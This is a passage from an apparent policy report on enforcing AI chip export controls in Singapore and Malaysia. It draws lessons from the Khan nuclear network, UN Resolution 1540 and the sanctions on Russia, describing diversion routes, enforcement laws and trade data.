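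CNBC's report, based on two unnamed sources, is consistent with a fall of about 7% in B300 rental prices in a month. Thousands of B300s, a newer Nvidia Blackwell model, have gone on sale since the rule took effect, and many had been intended for data centres serving Chinese companies. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled.

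These sales are themselves a risk, because an owner that has lost its main customer and still has a loan to repay needs a buyer quickly, and a smuggler may offer the best price. The destination control helps, because selling the servers to another company in Malaysia now requires a licence unless the buyer is American. That probably helps explain why Asian data centres are seeking US buyers. But Malaysia's customs officers would still have to stop an owner that ignored the requirement.

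Stan reports that China has threatened countermeasures. If Beijing penalises companies that disconnect Chinese customers, a data centre in Johor could face a US penalty for continuing to serve them and a Chinese penalty for cutting them off. Singapore's ministers have long tried to avoid this position.

### Singapore's request for trusted access

Singapore's trade and digital ministries said in a joint statement on 17 November that they were studying the details of the new US rules (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out the region’s data centre boom".

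The same day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said Singapore would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses. Ng reports that she stressed the country's wider relationship with the United States and the presence of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. American companies can already use the exclusion, so that effort matters most for Singaporean firms and other foreign companies there.

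Washington could grant trusted access by approving named companies in advance, as it did in the Emirates, or by processing applications faster for data centres that accept audits. It could also exempt the whole country, but that would bring back the problem of small resellers. On 18 November the two governments agreed to follow up on such arrangements but did not publish what they would be.

The tone had improved by 1 December. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said Washington was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he saw the country as a benchmark. Two weeks earlier, another part of the US government had listed Singapore as a diversion risk.

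Both positions can be true, because Singapore may have well-run data centres and also many trading firms through which chips can be diverted. A standard for trusted data centres would help the data centres, and if it required them to disclose their customers and allow serial-number checks, it would give inspectors the records they now lack. It would do little about a reseller with a rented office and no data centre. The State Department, where Helberg works, also can't grant the access on its own. It may be consulted when Commerce adds a country to the list, but Commerce issues the licences that Singapore's companies now need.

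## The Khan nuclear network and the UN rule on transit trade

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were earlier hubs for a more dangerous trade, in nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory, secretly sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His main product was the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the type of uranium used in bombs. In April 2004, soon after the network became public, the UN Security Council required every state to control the transit and re-export of goods for weapons of mass destruction. Singapore and Malaysia say that they enforce internationally agreed rules like this one, but not rules set by a single country. Their record on the UN rule, and that of the Emirates, is a good test of how much difference international agreement makes.

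### The route of the centrifuge parts

The fullest official account of the network's Malaysian part is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). It relies heavily on the word of one suspect, B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman with a computer company in Dubai. Tahir told the police that he began working for Khan in 1994 or 1995, and that his first job was to move two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran. He said the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

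Tahir gave the order for Libya's parts to SCOPE, a precision engineering factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff, who believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed in the factory, collected the drawings after each part was finished and told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk from his computer.

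SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore and machined it into 14 types of part. According to the police, it sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. One packing list named a second Dubai company, but Tinner had that consignment delivered to a third. SCOPE's paperwork covered the shipments only as far as Dubai, and the police believed that only Tahir and Tinner knew the parts were going on to Libya.

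In October 2003 German and Italian authorities stopped the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and removed five containers at the Italian port of Taranto. The containers held about 25,000 aluminium parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. President George W. Bush said in a speech, quoted by the Malaysian politician Lim Kit Siang, that the ship's manifest listed the contents as "used machine parts". A customs officer who relied on the manifest would have had no reason to open the containers.

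The seizure did not close the route. Tahir claimed that another supplier's equipment for Libya was on the same ship and went through untouched. He also said that two weeks later he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai, and that they arrived without trouble.

### What the police in each hub could do

| Hub | Its part in the trade | Local law at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
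| Singapore | Sale of the aluminium | An export control act from January 2003, but the metal was not a controlled item |
| Malaysia | Manufacture and export of the parts | No control on such parts |
| Dubai | Receipt of the parts and shipment to Libya | No export control law for nuclear goods |

Malaysia's police opened their investigation only after officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 visited them in November 2003. The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, because the country's atomic energy act did not cover such parts. They also showed photographs of the seized goods to experts at two Malaysian nuclear agencies, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, and their report plays down the importance of the parts. But the law did have this gap, as Malaysia's government later acknowledged.

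Dubai's officials had even weaker laws to enforce. In 1992 the American embassy in Abu Dhabi told a law firm that, as far as it knew, the Emirates had no export control laws. A US official later said some existed, but they covered things like stolen cars, drugs and art, according to *Dubai* by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology. The group believes that most of Khan's goods went through the Emirates. Dunne (2012) is more forgiving in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, pointing out that few states had comprehensive controls before 2004 and that smugglers chose Dubai as much for its location and huge port as for its weak laws.

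Malaysia had no suitable offence to charge Tahir with and had trouble deciding what to do with him. The day after the police report came out, the foreign minister would not discuss Tahir's future, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004). Malaysia detained him in May 2004 under its Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial, and released him in 2008. European courts convicted some of the suppliers. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch in 2008, and a Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012. Khan confessed on television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. No prosecution of the network's members in Dubai has become public.

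### What Resolution 1540 requires

Bush asked the Security Council for a new resolution on 23 September 2003, eleven days before the search of the BBC China, so the seizure can't have been his original reason. Amending the existing weapons treaties instead would have risked long and politically difficult negotiations, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The Khan revelations then gave the proposal more urgency. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* attributes the final text to both those revelations and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004.

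The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to have effective laws controlling the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means to deliver them. States must also set up controls on end users and on related services such as financing and transport, and impose civil or criminal penalties for violations.

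The duty would have applied to each leg of the SCOPE route. Malaysia would have needed a law allowing officials to stop the export and ask who the end user was. Dubai would have needed similar powers over goods passing through from Malaysia to Libya, even if they never entered the local market. Both would have needed penalties for middlemen who lied about the destination.

The resolution leaves much to each government's discretion. Controls have to be "appropriate" and "effective", but the text sets no deadline for passing them. The WTO notes that neither the resolution nor the committee that monitors it requires states to adopt any particular control list. A state could therefore pass a law quickly and then spend years deciding which goods it covered.

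### Why states that reject unilateral controls accepted it

UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a government that ignores the resolution breaks its own commitment. Some lawyers questioned whether the Council could make general law for the whole world in this way. The London think tank Chatham House concluded that states had to treat the resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice ruled otherwise.

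The Malaysian police report shows how much this mattered to one hub. The police objected to a "unilateral approach" in which a few countries controlled the investigation, but accepted that Malaysia, as a UN member, had a responsibility to investigate. They reported their findings to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and offered further help. In October 2005 Malaysia's cabinet decided that the country needed a comprehensive export law. MITI, the trade ministry, gives the UN obligation as the reason and admits that existing controls were not enough.

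A rule that applies to every country also reduces the trade a hub loses by enforcing it. If Dubai inspects cargo and Malaysia doesn't, some traders will move to Malaysia. The NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that traffickers used Malaysian ports more after Dubai tightened its transshipment controls under foreign pressure. A shared duty can't prevent this while one hub is years behind another, but it gives the stricter hub grounds to demand that the other catch up.

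### How slowly the duty became law

| | Singapore | United Arab Emirates | Malaysia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Federal Law No. 13 of 2007 | Strategic Trade Act 2010 |
| In force | January 2003 | 1 September 2007 | 1 April 2011 |
| Compared with Resolution 1540 | Almost 16 months before | 3 years and 4 months after | Almost 7 years after |

Singapore was already controlling strategic goods before the resolution. The other two had to write new laws, and their governments carried out the duty long after accepting it.

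In December 2004 the Emirates told the UN committee that it expected to complete a draft law "in the very near future". The law took effect almost three years later. It banned unlicensed exports of strategic goods and let the government block other exports on grounds such as national security, according to ExportLawBlog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* (2007). It referred to an attached table of controlled goods, but there was no table. Dunne found that as of March 2012 the government still had not formally published a control list, which he considered necessary for full enforcement.

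Some of the delay came from inexperience. According to a leaked US cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the Emirati delegation at a September 2007 workshop with American officials called export control a new field for the country and worried that it would be harder for a trading nation than for a manufacturing one. A trader may know much less than the manufacturer about what a product can do. Each of the seven emirates also had its own customs administration, and their declaration systems differed.

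Malaysia's lower house of Parliament passed the bill on 5 April 2010, four and a half years after the cabinet's decision and just before a nuclear security summit in Washington that the prime minister attended. Arms Control Wonk (2010) noted that the government denied a connection, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* argues that passing the law spared the government embarrassment at the summit. By then, according to the same institute, smugglers in many other criminal cases had used Malaysia as a transshipment point. MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* describes Malaysia as only the second country in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to have such a law.

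### The 2007 threat to label diversion hubs

The United States didn't rely on the UN duty alone. On 26 February 2007 it proposed a new category for countries that it considered "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007) didn't name any countries but set out criteria for choosing them:

- the volume of transit and transshipment;
- inadequate export and re-export controls;
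- a demonstrated inability to control diversion;
- a government that was not directly involved in diversion; and
- a government unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept goods.

The fourth criterion looks odd in a list of reasons for concern. It presumably separated hubs with weak controls from governments that were themselves smuggling and deserved harsher treatment. Countries in the group could expect more licence requirements, stricter reviews and delays while officials checked end users. The November 2026 chip rule contained a similar threat but no list of criteria.

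Observers took the Emirates to be the main target. In its comment on the proposal, the Wisconsin Project (2007) urged the Bureau to use the new category and pointed to more than two decades of diversions through the Emirates to India, Iran, Pakistan and others. The Emirates reacted within two weeks. On 12 March its economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said the government was approving a law it had written with the US Commerce Department, and that she was "very confident" of staying off the list (Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007)). Later that month a senior Commerce official told colleagues the Emirates would not be on the list, according to a Financial Times report that Burns (2007) quotes. The United States never put the category into effect.

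*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) counts the episode as a success because the countries created control systems before the rule was needed. That is partly right. Dunne reports that many people regard the proposal as the tipping point for the Emirati law. But that law had already been in draft for more than two years, and Malaysia took another three years to pass its own act. Washington also withdrew its threat against the Emirates in exchange for a draft, about five months before the law took effect. The Emirati government amended the law within a year, which Dunne takes as a sign that it may have rushed the first version.

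In April 2008 a leader of Dubai's Iranian business council said the new law "virtually had no effect", according to a New York Times report cited in ExportLawBlog's *Business as Usual in the UAE* (2008). An adviser to the crown prince disagreed, saying the country was monitoring re-exports more closely and blocking goods that could help Iran build weapons. Traders had reasons to describe business as normal, but without a published control list the law would have been hard to enforce broadly.

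Dunne thinks the Emirates made more progress after 2008, when it began a nuclear energy programme. Sellers of nuclear equipment needed to trust that it would not end up in a neighbour's weapons programme, so the prospect of reactors gave the government a reason to build the institutions behind the statute it had passed quickly under threat. It later required consent for the transit of goods on the main multilateral nuclear list, including in free trade zones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*.

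### Whether the laws work

The UN committee keeps a matrix of each state's relevant laws and measures. Much of the information comes from the states themselves, and an entry for a law doesn't show how many illegal shipments the law has stopped. Self-reporting can also be misleading about timing, as with the Emirati promise of 2004.

The Peddling Peril Index, by David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, scores 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, mostly about nuclear-related trade. It groups the indicators into five categories and gives the most weight to enforcement and to preventing the financing of illicit trade. Almost 20 years after the resolution, only 76 of the 200 had export laws as comprehensive as the index calls for, and the average score was 579 out of 1,300.

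| | Singapore | UAE | Malaysia | Hong Kong | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International commitment | 70 | 59 | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Legislation | 192 | 200 | 198 | 197 | 200 |
| Monitoring and detection | 166 | 166 | 145 | 162 | 200 |
| Preventing illicit financing | 265 | 163 | 190 | 105 | 400 |
| Enforcement | 348 | 312 | 305 | 58 | 400 |
| Total | 1,041 | 898 | 881 | 578 | 1,300 |
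| World rank | 5 | 36 | 40 | 95 | |

These scores are high for countries that once had no law to use against Khan's suppliers. The Emirates received full marks for legislation. Singapore ranks above Germany and Japan, and first among the 58 places that the index classes as transshipment concerns.

However, the scores are better evidence about laws than about results. Albright and colleagues relied mainly on public documents, the UN matrices and interviews with experts. They didn't visit the 200 countries or send them questionnaires, and some of the points depend on expert judgement. Their data come from 2022 and 2023, before most of the alleged false statements in the Aperia case. Hong Kong's scores are the same as mainland China's in every category, so they are weak evidence about Hong Kong itself. And a country that catches half of its smugglers could score the same as one that catches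 a tenth, because no one knows how many smugglers there are.

Prosecutions would be more direct evidence, but the best-documented older cases are American. In 2005 a US court sentenced Mohammed Farajbakhsh to seven months in prison for conspiring to export goods illegally to Iran through the Emirates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008). The Department of Justice (2008) lists another US case involving two Singapore residents and a trading company there, although Singapore's own export control act was already five years old. The hubs may have blocked shipments quietly or helped the Americans, but there is far less public evidence that they convicted traffickers under these laws than that they passed the laws.

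One cooperative arrangement looks useful. When a company in Germany applies to export nuclear-related goods to the Emirates, the Emirati licensing agency reviews the buyer's end-user declaration before Germany decides. Albright and colleagues recommend wider use of such agreements. A hub's officials can check a local company more easily than a foreign agency can, and they do it before the goods leave.

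### How far the nuclear case applies to AI chips

AI chip smugglers use much the same methods of concealment as the Khan network did. Tahir worked through several companies, gave an innocent-sounding purpose and named a false consignee. The supplier's records ended at the first foreign port. Singapore's police had a similar problem with Megaspeed's servers.

Centrifuge parts are hard to recognise, as Malaysia's nuclear experts found. But they are specialised, and almost nobody in a trading hub has a lawful reason to send thousands of them to Libya, so once officials know what the parts are for, they know that something is wrong. An officer can identify an AI server from its model number, but thousands of companies buy the same machine for ordinary business, so identifying it does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

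Suppose 1,000 shipments of AI servers go through a port and 30 of them are bound for a forbidden buyer. A screening method that flags 90% of the illegal shipments and 10% of the lawful ones would flag 27 illegal shipments and 97 lawful ones, so nearly four out of five flagged shipments would be lawful. A hub that depends on fast, predictable trade would be reluctant to hold up that many lawful shipments, even if the law allowed it.

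The chip trade is also far larger. The police valued SCOPE's whole order at RM13 million, or about US$3.4 million at the time. That would buy about 17 AI servers with eight H100s each, while the gap in Megaspeed's chip count was more than 6,000 servers. A tip from an intelligence service can stop one ship, but it can't replace routine records for a trade worth billions of dollars.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear parts in one respect, because partial enforcement achieves more. A few missed shipments can give a country the parts it lacks to start a centrifuge plant, so nuclear controls have to stop nearly everything. A large AI model needs thousands of chips, so a hub that stopped half of the diverted servers would substantially reduce the computing power smugglers could deliver. Remote access weakens this advantage, because a customer abroad can rent chips without anything being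 shipped, while someone would have to ship the uranium a centrifuge produces.

The biggest difference is political. All five permanent members of the Security Council, including China, voted for Resolution 1540, and any of them could have vetoed it. China would have no reason to vote for a UN rule that enforced American limits on its own computing power. Resolution 1540 applies to AI chips only where they are related to weapons of mass destruction, which is why Malaysia bases its chip rule on that link.

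## Sanctions on Russia: what made transit countries act

The limits on selling electronics to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 have no UN mandate, because Russia, like China, can veto any Security Council resolution. A coalition led by the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan imposed them. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan did not join, but traders there could buy the same goods and send them on to Russia. American chip controls put Singapore and Malaysia in a similar position. The Russian case is larger and older, with more than four years of trade data on what made such countries act.

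### The priority list and two ways of measuring the trade

The coalition focuses its enforcement on the common high priority list, a set of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. Wiśniewska (2025), in *A game of cat and mouse*, dates the first joint version to 3 March 2022 and counts 39 countries in the coalition by December 2024. The list now has 50 categories, each with a six-digit customs code. Integrated circuits are in the top tier, and lower tiers include radio equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. A customs officer can apply the list by reading a code on a form, without working out a chip's performance, but each code also covers goods with civilian uses.

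Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) therefore adds up what other countries report selling to Russia. It finds that imports of priority goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

The method misses some of the trade. The Emirates publish no product-level figures, Kazakhstan's end in February 2024, and any country under Western pressure has a reason to under-report. *How to Leverage the Financial System for Strengthening Export Controls on Russia?* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) puts imports of these goods at $12.5 billion in 2023, close to the level before the invasion. The true fall may therefore be much smaller than half.

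*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records up to December 2023, including about 12 million for 2022. Each record names the seller and, where there is one, the trademark, so the paper can follow a Western-brand product even if a factory in China made it and a trader in Hong Kong sold it. It compares Western brands with neutral brands of the same product, before and after the sanctions.

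Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70%. For industrial and dual-use goods, intermediaries in neutral countries had replaced roughly a fifth of the lost trade by 2023, and Russian buyers had replaced another 20–40% by switching to neutral brands. Russia went without the remaining 40–60%. The trade records behind these figures leave out most trade from Russia's customs union, which includes Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, so the intermediaries' actual share was probably higher.

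### How the hubs' trade grew

Traders adapted quickly. In the same customs records, neutral sellers' share of Western-brand imports began to rise in the second month after the sanctions and levelled off near 40% in mid-2023. For almost a quarter of the sanctioned Western-brand goods, the combination of product, brand and exporting country had never appeared in the data before.

Turkey exported $586 million of priority goods to Russia and its neighbours in 2023, five times the pre-war level, according to Financial Times figures in Today in the Markets (2024). The Emirates supplied about 5% of Russia's priority goods that year. Hong Kong became Russia's largest source of top-tier chips, but Risinger and colleagues find that it hardly made up for the loss of Dutch suppliers alone. Those suppliers had sold Russia about $20 million of these goods a month in 2021. Hong Kong's share of all priority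 goods grew little.

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan attract smugglers because goods can cross from there into Russia without customs checks. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) found in monthly export data that EU sales to both countries and to Armenia rose as direct sales to Russia collapsed. Some goods never reached their declared destination. For example, European exporters declared shipments to Kyrgyzstan by way of Russia, but Kyrgyz customs never recorded their arrival. Such shipments make up about half of the abnormal trade that Chupilkin and colleagues identified.

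The percentages for these small economies can mislead. According to Asia-Plus' *The European Union imposes sanctions against Kyrgyzstan*, the EU's sales of sensitive goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800% above the pre-war level. But Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, see little sign that the coalition's lost sales moved through the customs union on a large scale. The main exception is network equipment. Sales of it to the union rose sharply, mostly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia.

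### Official visits and lists of banned firms

Western governments first tried to persuade transit countries to act. Senior American officials travelled to Turkey, the Emirates and elsewhere to warn that companies could lose access to G7 markets, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The EU's sanctions envoy visited Kyrgyzstan several times. Wiśniewska concludes that governments outside the coalition rarely stopped the trade on their own initiative but often did so under pressure, especially where business with the West was worth far more than business with Russia, as in Turkey.

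The effect of the visits alone is hard to see in the figures. Turkey's sales of priority goods still rose fivefold, and Kyrgyzstan's purchases from Europe were still very high three years into the war. Visits also let governments deliver a specific threat in person, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the visit from that of the threat.

The coalition has also blacklisted individual traders. In April 2026 the EU tightened export restrictions on 28 more firms in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the Emirates and Thailand, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Neither group of trade researchers isolates the effect of such listings on volumes or prices. New routes appeared quickly, which suggests that a small trader is easy to replace. A company with a legitimate business to protect has more reason to change its conduct. The day it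 announced the new restrictions, the EU also took five foreign financial firms off its list after they promised to stop the conduct that had put them there.

### The threat to foreign banks

In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allows the US Treasury to sanction foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank earns a small fee on a payment for a crate of electronics, but it could lose most of its international business if the Treasury cuts it off from the dollar. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia began to delay or refuse payments connected with Russia.

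Exports along several routes fell steeply in the following months, though not all at once. The Turkish figures below are from the Financial Times, and the others are from Risinger and colleagues.

| Exporter and goods | High point | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey: priority goods to Russia and its neighbours | About $155 million in the last quarter of 2023 | $93 million in the first quarter of 2024 |
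| India: electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras | $137 million in August 2024 | $7 million in September 2024 |
| Malaysia: bearings, optical parts and similar goods | $20 million in August 2024 | Under $1 million a month for most of 2025 |
| Thailand: all priority goods | $32 million in February 2025 | No later figures |

The order had a quick effect in Turkey but did not end the trade, as Turkey was still selling $93 million a quarter, about three times as much as before the war. The threat also reduced trade in goods that nobody had banned, because refusing a Russian customer costs a cautious bank less than examining each invoice. Turkey's total exports to Russia in the first half of 2024 were 28.3% lower than a year earlier, according to Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*, so the effect lasted at least six months. Some Turkish payments for Russian oil also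 ran into trouble, even though the order did not explicitly target energy.

India is the more revealing case because its sales, which were between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023, rose sharply after the order. In July 2024 the deputy US Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a letter containing a thinly veiled threat. Sales peaked the next month, perhaps because traders were completing existing orders, and then fell by 95%. The letter apparently persuaded Indian banks to act when the general threat had not. The fall may have had other causes, since India and Russia were also trying to rebalance their trade.

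China, by far the largest supplier, kept its share of around three-quarters. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Russia pays for Chinese goods did not rise immediately after the order. It grew over the war to about 300% in 2025, meaning Russia paid four times as much as China's other customers for goods under the same customs code. Across all suppliers, the premium was below 50% for most of the war. These figures are rough, because one code can cover both cheap and expensive models, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021.

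The customs records that identify trademarks give a better measure of what evasion costs. They show that Western-brand goods became about 25% more expensive relative to neutral-brand goods. At that price, a buyer with a fixed budget would get a fifth fewer goods, even if every shipment arrived.

### Written promises not to resell

A seller can also require the buyer to promise in writing that the goods won't go to Russia. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted* describes a sample form that the US government published for customers buying goods under nine of the priority codes. Since March 2024, EU law has required exporters of many sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts, and the April 2026 package added a "no Russia" clause for sales of tankers.

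No good figures show how these promises affected volumes or prices. They came into use at about the same time as the bank threat, so a fall in 2024 could be due to either. A promise won't stop a buyer who already intends to break it, and the seller's claim for damages is worth little if the buyer was a shell company that has since closed. The promise may be mainly useful as evidence. In Singapore, a false promise could support the same fraud charge that prosecutors brought against Aperia's officers.

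### The EU's ban on sales to Kyrgyzstan

Since June 2023 the EU has had the power to ban sales of particular goods to an entire country that fails to prevent re-export. It first used this power on 23 April 2026, when it banned sales of computer-controlled machine tools and certain telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that the ban is based on the risk of the destination, not of the firms in a transaction. Kyrgyz firms that follow the rules therefore lose their EU suppliers of these goods too.

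Kyrgyzstan faced the possibility of an EU ban for almost three years, but the trade continued, perhaps because the EU seemed unlikely to act. On the day of the EU's decision, according to The Times of Central Asia, President Sadyr Japarov was in Moscow reaffirming his country's partnership with Vladimir Putin. A government with such close ties to the final buyer has more to lose by complying than Turkey did.

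It is too early to measure the ban's effect. The most likely alternative routes run through nearby countries. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* cites a report that shipments of some priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan had already grown in 2025. Kazakhstan is in the same customs union as Kyrgyzstan and Russia, so a trader who moved there would still have an open border with Russia.

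### Displacement from one hub to another

Suppose hub A sends $100 million of controlled electronics to Russia each month and hub B sends $20 million. Hub A's banks then start refusing payments, and some of its traders open offices in hub B.

| Monthly exports, $ million | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub A | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Hub B | 20 | 55 | +35 |
| Total | 120 | 95 | −25 |

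Hub A can truthfully report a fall of 60%, but Russia's supply is down by only 21%. The calculation is:

fall in total = fall in hub A × (1 − share that moves elsewhere)

Here 35 of the 60 (58%) moves, so the total falls by 60 × 0.42, or about 25. If all the trade moved, hub A's effort would only raise the smugglers' costs.

The real share is uncertain. Turkey's quarterly sales of priority goods fell by about $62 million in early 2024, and by June India was selling roughly that much more per month than in 2023. Thailand had its record month after Malaysia's exports had fallen. Both sequences look like displacement, but the data don't show that the same goods or traders moved. Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade* also suggests that displacement was incomplete, since it reports that extra shipments to Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia did not make up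 for Turkey's drop.

The American response to India suggests that governments can limit displacement by tracking the total reaching the buyer and acting against a new route within months. The EU took almost three years to use its power against one country.

### Singapore's own restrictions on Russia

Singapore announced within days of the invasion that it would impose sanctions on Russia. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that Singapore had co-sponsored. Three days later, Foreign Minister Balakrishnan told Parliament that Singapore had "rarely acted" to impose sanctions without a binding Council decision but would do so now (*Ministerial Statement on the Situation in Ukraine and its Implications*, 2022). According to Jaipragas in the South China Morning Post, this was only the second time Singapore had imposed sanctions without such a decision.

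The ban came into force on 16 March, through an amendment to Singapore's import and export regulations. It covers export, transshipment and transit to Russia, wherever the goods were made (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2022). It applies to everything on Singapore's military list and to three categories of its dual-use list: electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. The government needed no new act of Parliament, and the ban took effect 16 days after the minister's speech.

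A separate notice from the central bank, in force from 14 March, bars financial institutions in Singapore from financing shipments of those goods to Russia from Singapore "or any other jurisdiction". It therefore covers sales that a Singapore firm arranges but that never pass through the port. In the chip trade, Singapore's permit and brokering rules do not cover such sales. A similar notice for AI chips would give banks a reason to ask where the servers are going.

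Singapore justified its sanctions by arguing that small states need to defend sovereignty and the UN Charter. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sanctions and Restrictions Against Russia in Response to its Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) cites Russia's veto in the UN Security Council, the "unprecedented gravity" of the attack and similar action by many other countries. In April the ministry also pointed to a General Assembly resolution condemning the invasion, which 141 countries had supported, but acknowledged that it was not legally binding.

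Singapore says its export regulations follow multilateral regimes and UN sanctions, but they also contain the export ban on Russia, which neither required. Its refusal to enforce the US chip controls therefore reflects a policy choice rather than a legal limit.

The choice is still fairly consistent. Balakrishnan told Parliament that "instead of choosing sides, we uphold principles", and an invasion breaks a principle that Singapore depends on for its survival, while a Chinese company training a language model does not. Singapore also joined dozens of countries in acting against Russia, whereas the chip rules are mainly those of one power against its rival. Even on Russia, it did not adopt all of the coalition's measures. Maritime Professional's *Singapore Companies Should Manage Own Risks in Russian Oil Trade, Minister Says* reports that Singapore stayed out of the EU's oil ban and only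 told companies about it in circulars, as it later did with the chip controls.

Singapore's small trade with Russia probably mattered as well. Russia took about 0.1% of Singapore's exports, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Balakrishnan warned Singaporeans to expect some pain, but a comparable ban on exports to China would put far more trade at risk. The Russian measures show that Singapore will act without the UN when the principle is clear, many other countries are acting too and little trade is at risk, but they don't show whether it would still act if much more trade were at risk.

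The ban's effectiveness is harder to judge. Singapore's exports to Russia fell from $869 million in 2018 to $137 million in 2023, according to the trade-data site OEC, but some of the drop may predate the war. Risinger and colleagues count Singapore as a member of the sanctions coalition, while Wiśniewska names it as a route by which Russia imported electronics without the brand owners' consent. Both can be right, because Singapore's ban covers only goods on its strategic list. That list defines goods mostly by technical specifications, so an ordinary component can be on the coalition's priority list and still be legal to send from Singapore to Russia.

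### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

AI chips should be easier to trace than most of the goods Russia buys. The priority list covers goods from bearings to cameras, made by many manufacturers, while a few companies make most AI chips and servers. India's exports in its peak month were worth $137 million, which would buy only about 5,500 H100s, or fewer than 700 eight-chip servers. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of that many chips, but they could not individually check $137 million of small electronic parts.

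A manufacturer determined to keep its goods out of a sanctioned country can succeed only in part. Chupilkin and colleagues found that imports fell furthest for Western brands whose owners had announced that they were leaving Russia. Intermediaries' share and prices also rose most for those brands, because buyers still wanted the goods. The problem is worse for AI servers because they are so valuable. One pallet can be worth more than $200,000, which is enough to pay for a shell company, false labels and an air ticket.

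Bank pressure might also work less well against chip smuggling. A Turkish bank could see that the customer was Russian, but when chips are diverted through Singapore, the payment may come from a Singapore company and the invoice may name a data centre in Malaysia, so the bank sees nothing unusual unless it knows who supplied the money. Remote access is a partial exception, because a Chinese company that rents computing power has to keep paying for it, and those payments could reveal a customer that customs officers would never see.

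China's role is the most important difference. It could sell Russia substitutes for many Western goods, and it was too large for the coalition to cut off. In the chip trade China is the buyer, and no neutral country makes a comparable substitute for Nvidia's best chips. Closing the hubs could therefore reduce China's supply of computing power more than closing the Turkish route reduced Russia's supply of electronics. But China could also retaliate against a hub much more forcefully than Russia could, and Singapore and Malaysia trade far more with China than Turkey ever did with Russia.

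## What an AI agreement would need to require of hubs

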